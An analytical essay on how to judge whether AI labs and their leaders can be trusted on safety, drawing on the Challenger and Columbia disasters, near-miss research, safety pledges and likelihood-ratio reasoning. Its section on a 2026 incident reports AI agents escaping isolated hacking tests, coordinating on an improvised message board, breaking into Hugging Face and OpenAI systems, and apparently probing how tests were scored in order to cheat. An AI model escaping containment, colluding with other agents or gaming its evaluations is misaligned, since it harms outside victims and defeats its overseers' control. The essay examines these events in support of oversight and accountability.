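A record can also look clean because people have counted warnings as successes. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape from a joint in one of the booster rockets. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without a loss.

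The design did not allow for any damage to the seals, but engineers found erosion on one after the second flight, in 1981. The shuttle had returned safely, so they studied the damage, decided there was enough margin, and kept flying. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. One argument for flying on was that erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, which officials called a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, replied that the seals should not have eroded at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong.

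Feynman also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. A run of 24 safe flights is only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', so nobody could tell from the record who was right. The loss of the 25th flight was about 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights.

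NASA could have learned much more from the damaged seals than from the shuttles' safe returns. Suppose a sound design damages a seal on 2% of flights and never loses a shuttle, while a flawed design damages a seal on 30% of flights and loses the shuttle on one in ten of those flights. A shuttle's return is, by itself, very slight evidence that the design is sound, because it happens on 100% of flights with a sound design and 97% with a flawed one. But a return with a damaged seal is strong evidence of a flaw, because it happens on 2% of flights with a sound design and 27% with a flawed one. One such flight should raise a 10% chance of a flaw to 60%.

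On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the cold could stop the seals from working. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, and some of those had taken place in warm weather, so the link with temperature looked weak. Including the undamaged flights would have made the link obvious, because seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints colder than 18°C (65°F) but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and NASA went ahead with the launch.

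The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of faults "the normalization of deviance". She concluded that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and believed their own analysis, and had not knowingly gambled with lives. An AI lab's leaders could make the same mistake while sincerely caring about safety.

NASA's experience did not prevent a second loss either. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on at least seven earlier launches without disaster, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

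### When people mistake near misses for successes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, or did so only in part. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. This form of outcome bias is harmful because an organisation that praises a lucky manager has no reason to fix the problem.

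A second set of studies tested whether near misses also change what people do next. In one, students chose the daily operations of a simulated vehicle. They could consult estimates of wheel damage, and their payoffs depended on the results. Dillon and Tinsley told only one of two groups about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option.

That choice could be rational if the near misses showed the danger was smaller than people had thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their results suggested that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If the same happens at AI labs, asking staff to estimate that probability won't reveal that they have become complacent. Checking whether they take greater risks after an incident that ended well would be more informative.

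Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer if they see it as one that almost did. In research described by Georgetown University, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley similarly found that airlines became safer after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after those without clear warning signs.

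A near miss is reassuring if a safeguard stopped the harm as its designers intended. If an AI agent tries to reach the internet and a barrier blocks it, the lab has learned that the agent misbehaves, but also that the barrier can stop it. If the agent gets through and merely happens to do nothing harmful, the lab has learned that the agent misbehaves and that the barrier can fail.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

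OpenAI missed several warnings of this kind before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

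OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe what the company had noticed beforehand:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Those who led the response in July did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during a hacking test | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
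| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of an internal service | Shut the service down, blocked known weaknesses, and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity on internal systems | Began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

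The warnings resemble the seal damage seen on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. OpenAI had designed the tests to keep agents isolated, but the agents repeatedly escaped. The tests continued because nobody had noticed any harm to outsiders.

To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, without hindsight, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But there is a good case against the decision that doesn't depend on what happened later. The responders had already linked the activity to agents using a message board and moving through the network, and pausing a test does little harm compared with a break-in. OpenAI's warning the previous December about its models' hacking abilities was another reason to pause.

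OpenAI also ran these tests without the automated monitors it used on many training runs, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had at the time might have been less effective, because it has improved its monitoring since the incident, but running a hacking test without them was a poor decision whatever the outcome.

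OpenAI deserves less blame for failing to foresee how well the agents would cooperate. Even Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about how OpenAI handles warnings than about how well its leaders predict what AI will do. It is also stronger evidence about the organisation than about Sam Altman personally, since nothing OpenAI has published shows what he knew before 19 July.

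### How much credit for openness and repair?

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role in the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day. This was quick, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. OpenAI's disclosures in August were more impressive. It revealed the warnings it had missed in May and June and admitted that its training may have encouraged the agents to cheat. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either fact, so a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have kept quiet.

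OpenAI also gave METR's investigators six days on its premises and access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from the report, but METR says the report points out every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings.

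METR did not examine the events in training in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so our knowledge of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. That is a reasonable standard for judging a company's decisions, although METR had enough access to establish a great deal about the agents' behaviour.

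OpenAI's repairs delayed its own work. It paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also changed the default for when staff are unsure about an alert. On 27 June the default was to continue the test, but after the most severe alerts staff now have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

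These changes count in OpenAI's favour, but less than if it had made them in June. After a public break-in, with state attorneys general asking questions, even a careless company would probably have tightened its security. A better test will be whether OpenAI still stops work for ambiguous alerts once public attention has faded and a competitor is about to release a better model.

### Why a careful lab can seem more dangerous

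In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. A lab that has announced no such incident may have safer models, or it may not have checked for such incidents.

Suppose one lab has 10 incidents in a year, notices 8 and publishes them all. Another has 20, notices 4 and publishes 1. The first lab appears eight times as dangerous but has half as many incidents. If customers and governments punish labs for the number of incidents they publish, they also give every lab a reason to stop looking for them.

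NASA's history suggests that a fall in near-miss reports can be a bad sign. The space shuttle Columbia launched at a time when staff were reporting few near misses. Madsen found that near-miss reporting at NASA improved when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project, according to BYU News.

A lab can't explain away every incident by saying that it reports more than other labs, however. Reporting bias is smaller for incidents that harm outsiders, because the victims can report them. For incidents inside a lab, we can ask how much of its models' activity the lab monitors and what it has committed to publish. Comparing incidents per million monitored tasks is fairer than comparing totals, provided the labs do similar work and define incidents the same way.

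Incidents that outsiders discover independently can also help estimate how many a lab misses. Suppose outsiders find ten incidents at a lab, and the lab had already reported six of them. If the ten are typical, the lab reports about 60% of its incidents, so a published total of 30 implies about 50 in all. Serious incidents are easier for both sides to find, so the true number is probably higher. The Hugging Face attack would count as one OpenAI missed, because the victim disclosed it three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover it.

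## Have AI labs kept their safety promises?

A lab has much more control over whether it keeps its promises than over how many incidents it has or how well its products sell. If a company promised to publish its safety tests with each new model, luck has little to do with whether it did. These promises are also about safety itself, so we don't have to assume that skill at predicting AI progress carries over to safety.

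How much a kept promise shows depends on what it cost. Suppose, for illustration, that reliable labs keep 95% of cheap promises and 80% of expensive ones, while unreliable labs keep 85% and 20%. The likelihood ratios are then:

| Promise | If the lab keeps it | If the lab breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1.1 in favour of reliability | 3 against |
| Expensive | 4 in favour of reliability | 4 against |

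Keeping a promise that is easy to keep is almost no evidence that a lab is reliable, because nearly every lab would keep it. Breaking such a promise is a bad sign, because the lab had so little to gain by breaking it. Studies that simply count kept promises therefore mix strong evidence with weak evidence.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

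They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the White House's wording, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The average for this was either 17% or 23%, because the paper gives the software company Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. Scores were highest (92%) for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models of that kind and could pass by default.

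Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies had published, though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that kept 80% of its promises but published proof for only two thirds of those would score 53%, the average. Secrecy may explain some of the low marks for protecting model weights, since a detailed description of a company's defences could help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points available, so companies can evidently disclose something about their defences.

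In other ways, the scoring was generous. Companies got credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers.

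Only Google and the start-up Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. OpenAI didn't earn it, which is consistent with Jan Leike's complaint when he resigned that year, but Anthropic, the company he joined, didn't earn it either.

### Three companies and their own rules

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading labs promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A framework names levels of risk and says what the company will do if a model reaches them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether companies comply. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases in which it thinks they did not:

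| Company | Its rule | What it did | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Don't release a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test | Released a coding model that scored 71.9%, one week after publishing the rule | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
| OpenAI | Add safeguards against models acting on unintended goals once a model is highly capable at hacking | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with measures that, it conceded, might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that can also work alone for long periods |
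| Google | Run new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance | Updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and published no new evaluation | The update ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied |

The case against xAI is the clearest, because its rule set a numerical limit and the company could easily have written in an exception for coding models. xAI had also published its full framework six months after its own deadline under the Seoul commitments. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the honesty test, just inside the limit. That could be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if xAI had adjusted the model until it passed.

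Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the rule. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI's reading is also hard to apply, because the company says it has no robust way to measure whether a model can work alone for long periods. If that ability triggers the safeguards, nobody can reliably tell when the rule applies.

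When pressed, Google told the Midas Project that it had run additional tests and found the update safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that the Deep Think update had been running on this new model all along. If so, publishing the evaluation a week late did little harm, but Google's first answer was wrong, which is a better reason than the delay to distrust what it says next.

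The Midas Project looks for violations, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often labs break their rules. In each case, the company decided for itself what its rule meant, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release.

### Grades from seven experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more ground. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and 37 indicators, including safety tests, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded the companies in six areas, each reviewer covering the areas they knew best. The overall score is the average across areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0:

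| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

(The text of the index gives OpenAI a C+ instead of a C. Its score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.)

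The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its own framework. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall grade was C+, the same as in the previous edition. The grade averages so many things that a company can give up one of its most important promises without its grade falling.

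### Do the grades measure safety or disclosure?

Like Wang and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies disclose. It acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor safety from poor transparency. Its grades would therefore be too low for a careful lab that discloses little and too high for a lab that writes excellent documents but ignores them.

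The institute also has positions of its own. Its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a statement it organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could reasonably disagree with that statement and still be careful. But these are only two of ten indicators in one of six areas. If the indicators and the areas were each weighted equally, these two would account for about 3% of the overall score, or 0.14 points at most, and Anthropic leads xAI by 2 points.

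The reviewers' opinions probably matter more, because they chose their own weights and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment the institute published. Strict reviewers would lower every company's grade, so the ranking should be more trustworthy than the grades.

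The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so a halo effect could have raised the famous labs' scores. It can't have been decisive, since xAI is famous and rich and still failed. Wang and colleagues, who had to support each score with a source and a quotation, also placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both studies drew on many of the same kinds of company documents. The large gaps in the index are probably real, but the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to show which is safer.

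### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, sets out what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning its own recommendations. The main differences are:

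| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The required security isn't ready | "We will pause training" | Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain why, and its board must approve if the rival's conduct is a major reason |
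| Government-backed thieves might steal the most capable models | Anthropic must be able to stop them | Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry |
| The public wants to know the risks | Summaries of safety reports with each new model | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

The company's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests had been less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable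 to meet the strictest security requirements without their help.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, since any other conclusion could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think they made unreasonable judgements as a result. His argument is serious, but it also supports having someone outside the company run the tests, which would have removed much of the pressure and kept the pledge.

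In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports, and that Anthropic will still mostly assess itself. They were critical at first but became more favourable, partly because they had never expected the company to pause and thought it better for the company to say so. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

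Gallagher is more critical. Just before a California law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it. Anthropic kept its detailed promises in its voluntary policy, where it could change them without breaking the law, and it changed them soon afterwards.

### Revising a promise or abandoning it

A company that never revises its promises will sometimes keep one that no longer makes sense. Looking at when the company made a change, whether it had learned something new, and what it offered instead helps distinguish a justified revision from an excuse.

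Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to pause, which is better than dropping it on the day of a release. But Karnofsky says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, so they could foresee that the pledge might require a pause. An earlier change looks worse. In May 2025, the same month its new security standard took effect, Anthropic removed the requirement that the standard prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to model weights. The company argued that the dangers didn't warrant such protection. That may be right, but a lab struggling to meet its own deadline would have made the same change.

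Among the reasons for dropping the pledge, competition was obvious from the start, but nobody could have known in 2023 how inconclusive the tests would be. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and the second version widened this exception, as Williams and Freund note. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says he already thought then that protecting models from governments would be unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon. He expected companies to revise their policies and did not expect people to treat them as binding. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that they were binding.

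He deserves credit for admitting this, but it is awkward for anyone who relied on the pledge. A lab that intends a promise only as a target should say so when it makes the promise.

In return, Anthropic offered structured reports that explain why it decided to go ahead despite the risks. These have some value, since no other frontier lab publishes them, according to Williams and Freund. But publishing reports is a much smaller commitment than pausing. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases very capable models. Those promises would have been fairly easy to keep and to check, so their absence counts slightly against the company.

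Anthropic's later conduct fits its stated reasons. If one company can't safely pause alone, it should want a law that binds everyone. Williams and Freund complained in March that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for such a law. Amodei's November essay proposed one. He also reported a training delay, which came after the policy had dropped its general promise to pause.

On balance, Anthropic seems partly justified in revising a promise that it should have worded more modestly. The company announced the change, explained it and kept the old versions public. xAI, by contrast, left its rule in place and released a model that did not meet it. Anthropic's old policy also had effects while it lasted. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons.

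### Would any leader have done the same?

In July 2024 the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, they reasoned that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety has to behave much like the others. Four labs have since weakened their pledges, which supports their view. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support a slowdown, but the Future of Life Institute points out that none of them offered to go first.

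If competition is strong enough to make most leaders drop a safety pledge, dropping one is weak evidence that a leader is unreliable. Suppose competition would lead 90% of unreliable leaders and 75% of reliable ones to abandon a promise to pause development even if rivals continue. Unreliable leaders would then be only 1.2 times as likely as reliable ones to break the promise. But the next promise of this kind will probably fail too, whoever makes it, so a government shouldn't rely on one even from a leader it trusts.

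Competition is a much weaker excuse for breaking promises that were easy to keep. Google could have published its evaluation on the day of the update without losing ground to competitors, and xAI could have decided whether its honesty limit covered coding models before it announced the limit. Lapses like these are better evidence of how a company is run than its dropping a pledge that hardly any company could have kept without falling behind.

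## How should the evidence be combined?

Anyone deciding how far to trust the head of an AI lab will have several kinds of evidence, such as an early bet that succeeded, some popular products, a few forecasts and a dropped pledge. A simple way to combine them is to multiply their likelihood ratios, but the answer will be badly wrong if the ratios are for a different claim or if two pieces of evidence reflect the same fact.

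### A procedure

1. Name the exact judgement that someone would be relying on.
2. List all the person's past bets and forecasts on related subjects, including the failures.
3. Find out what the person knew and said before each result, from dated documents if possible.
4. Discount the successes for chance, and discount later ones for the money, staff and reputation that earlier ones brought.
5. Give evidence more weight the closer it is to safety.
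6. Add the lab's conduct, meaning its promises, its near misses and what it did about them.
7. State the remaining uncertainty, and say which assumptions matter most.

The first step is to name the judgement, because someone who starts with the evidence will be tempted to pick a claim that suits it. For example, a famous bet on large models is good evidence that a person understands large models, but it is easy to conclude from it that they understand AI in general, and then that they understand its dangers.

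### An invented lab

Alder is an invented lab that bet early on large models and later released two popular products. Suppose a government wants to know whether Alder's head would notice a serious danger in a new model in time and delay its release until the lab had dealt with it. Suppose also that 30% of people who run such labs would do so, or odds of 30 to 70 (0.43).

An admirer might count the bet and the two products as three independent successes, each three times as likely if the head has this ability. The ratios multiply to 27, which raises the odds to 11.6:1 and the probability to 92%.

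A fuller search finds a second early bet, on household robots, which failed. In a memo from the time, the head gave each bet about even odds. Winning one of two such bets isn't remarkable, and it is mainly evidence of foresight about AI progress. But people who expected powerful AI early also had longer to think about its dangers, so we set the ratio for the early bets at 1.5.

By the time Alder released its products, it had raised more money from investors than nearly all its rivals. Suppose that among labs in that position, 77% of those whose leaders have foresight succeed again, compared with 70% of the rest. The likelihood ratio for the later success is then only 1.1.

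The head has also made a dozen dated forecasts about accidents and misuse, and did slightly better than other specialists on the same questions. These forecasts are the evidence most directly about safety, but a small lead over twelve questions is weak evidence, so we give them a ratio of 1.3. Alder also dropped two safety pledges, which we should count as one piece of evidence because it dropped both in a single policy revision. If 45% of heads with the ability would have dropped them under the same competitive pressure, and 75% of heads without it, the ratio is 0.6.

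| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 30% |
| Early bets | 1.5 | 39% |
| Later success | 1.1 | 41% |
| Risk forecasts | 1.3 | 48% |
| Dropped pledges | 0.6 | 36% |

Most of the difference from the admirer's 92% comes from the successes themselves, which raise the probability only to 41%. All these figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such ratios for real labs. Writing them down is still useful, because we can change one at a time and see how much it matters:

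| Change | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Start from 10% instead of 30% | 13% |
| Start from 50% | 56% |
| The early bets are no evidence about safety (ratio 1) | 27% |
| The early bets are strong evidence (3) | 52% |
| The risk forecasts are much better than other people's (3) | 56% |
| Competition would have made nearly anyone drop the pledges (0.83) | 43% |

Near misses could matter just as much. Suppose Alder's staff had carried on testing after its agents escaped from a test, and that this is half as likely at a lab whose head has the ability as at one whose head lacks it. The probability that Alder's head has the ability would fall from 36% to 22%. If Alder had instead stopped a test at the first ambiguous alert, with no outsider watching, and this is twice as likely under a head with the ability, the probability would rise from 36% to 52%.

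Someone generous on every point might use ratios of 2, 1.3, 2 and 0.83, and reach 65%. Someone harsh might give no credit for the successes or the forecasts, use 0.4 for the pledges, and reach 15%. A fair summary is about a third, though anything from 15% to 65% is defensible. That range is wide but may be enough for a decision. For example, a government that would waive outside testing only if it were 90% sure of the head would require testing at any estimate in the range.

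### When we can multiply

*Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) explains the condition with a criminal case. DNA from the crime scene matches a suspect, which is 100 times as likely if the DNA is his as if it isn't. An eyewitness also identifies him, which has a 50% probability if the DNA is his and a 10% probability if it isn't, a ratio of 5. If the witness knew nothing about the DNA test, the combined ratio is 100 × 5 = 500.

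Now suppose the witness had heard about the match. That makes the witness more likely to identify him whether the DNA is his (90%) or not (30%). The witness's ratio drops to 3, and the combined ratio drops to 300.

We can multiply the separate ratios if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one piece of evidence does not change the probability of the other. Otherwise the rule is:

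ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among cases where A has already happened

Alder's 1.1 is a ratio of this second kind, because it compares only labs that had already won an early bet and raised money. The risk forecasts can overlap with the early bets. If the head predicted that AI would become good at hacking only because of a general belief in scaling, we have already counted that belief. The forecasts add evidence only where the head was right about harm and other believers in scaling were wrong.

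Fenton and Neil also warn that a likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence properly only if one of the two claims must be true. We should therefore compare leaders who have the ability with all those who lack it. Comparing Alder's head only with openly reckless leaders would inflate the ratio, because even a mediocre leader looks careful beside them.

*Parallel evidence schemes*, a guide to forensic evidence from the University of Dundee, advises scientists to justify every assumption of independence, but acknowledges that they have little data to do this with. There is even less data on AI labs, so whoever does the calculation has to estimate how far the evidence overlaps, though even a rough allowance for overlap is much better than none.

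People often make no allowance for information that their sources share. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. In one round, four computers produced independent estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw these numbers. Another group saw the 12, and then the average of 12 with each of the others (10.5, 11 and 6). The second group knew how its numbers had been calculated and could have worked back to 7.75. Anyone who averaged the four numbers as shown would have answered 9.9, because the 12 influenced all of them.

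Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that the median score in the second group was 0.68, on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The error almost disappeared when people had only two messages to combine. It also disappeared for most people when the researchers drew their attention to the overlap by giving them both kinds of message. Someone assessing a lab could similarly note beside each piece of evidence which other pieces it depends on, so that ten admiring profiles that retell one story about a founder count as one piece of evidence.

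People have similar trouble combining legal evidence. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* found that people who combined a lot of evidence in their heads overvalued redundant testimony and even treated contradictory testimony as support.

### Forecasts and decisions on file

Better records would make the ratios less of a guess. Medical researchers have already tried one method, registering what they plan to measure before they start. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed too, and better routine care may have made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. But a fall from 57% to 8% suggests that many researchers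 had been choosing which result to emphasise after seeing the data.

Labs can register forecasts as well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had done so for GPT-4, using much smaller models to predict how well GPT-4 would solve programming problems. The predictions were mostly accurate, but OpenAI published them together with the results, so outsiders can't verify when it made them. A lab could deposit its forecasts with an outside body that would publish all of them on a fixed date, so that the lab couldn't leave out the failures.

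The wording of a forecast needs as much care as its date. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that forecasters who appear to have been wrong tend to say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. A useful forecast includes a number, a deadline and the name of the person who will decide whether it came true.

For each important decision, such as whether to release a model or continue a risky test, a lab could also record the options, the probabilities, any objections from staff and what would have changed the decision. Memory is a poor substitute for such a record. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results were. Afterwards, the students tended to remember their probabilities for the things that happened as higher than they had been.

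There is less evidence that keeping such records improves the decisions themselves. They are mainly useful here because they help outsiders tell a bad decision from a good one that turned out badly. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to continue its hacking test, for example, would be easier to judge with such a record.

### Asking the staff

A lab's employees often know about problems before its leaders do, and a forecasting tournament lets them express their doubts as probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's best methods beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. Training and working together each improved accuracy by about 10%. Better ways of combining the forecasts improved it by a further 35%, so a lab should not just average its employees' answers.

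Some companies have used prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and the conglomerate Koch Industries in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. Ford's market predicted weekly car sales with an average squared error 25% lower than that of the company's own expert. The evidence for that advantage is only moderate, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

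Google's prediction markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. One goal was to hire a senior executive for a new project, and the company missed it for six quarters in a row. An executive who reported this to the staff said their "extremely harsh" bets showed that they had seen it coming. The company then changed its plans and met the goal in the next quarter.

The markets at Google were too optimistic at first, but this bias had disappeared by the end of the period. People who worked on a project, or had friends who did, were more likely to bet on its success. A safety market should therefore include staff from outside the team building the model. Cowgill helped to create Google's markets, so he had some reason to present them favourably. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of such markets at Google and many other companies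 as mixed.

A lab could run a forecasting tournament in which staff predict whether outside testers will get round a new safeguard within a month, or whether the safety team will finish its tests before the planned release. Such questions resolve quickly and often enough to build a record. The lab's head should answer them too, privately and before seeing anyone else's answers, because otherwise the results will measure only the staff's judgement. They won't reveal much about anyone's skill at predicting catastrophes, which are too rare to score.

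### Hiding the name and the result

Blinded review addresses the halo effect. Jürgen Huber and colleagues showed its value in 2022 with a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. They sent the paper to reviewers with one of the names on it, or with neither. Of the reviewers who saw the little-known author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw the laureate's.

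There are so few frontier labs that hiding a decision's outcome from reviewers may be easier than hiding the lab's name. Reviewers could read the file on an internal test as it stood on the day of the decision and say whether they would have gone ahead. If the file covers an event that never became public, they can't be influenced by how it turned out. Mixing in invented cases would make it harder to guess which files ended in trouble.

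### Who pays the auditor?

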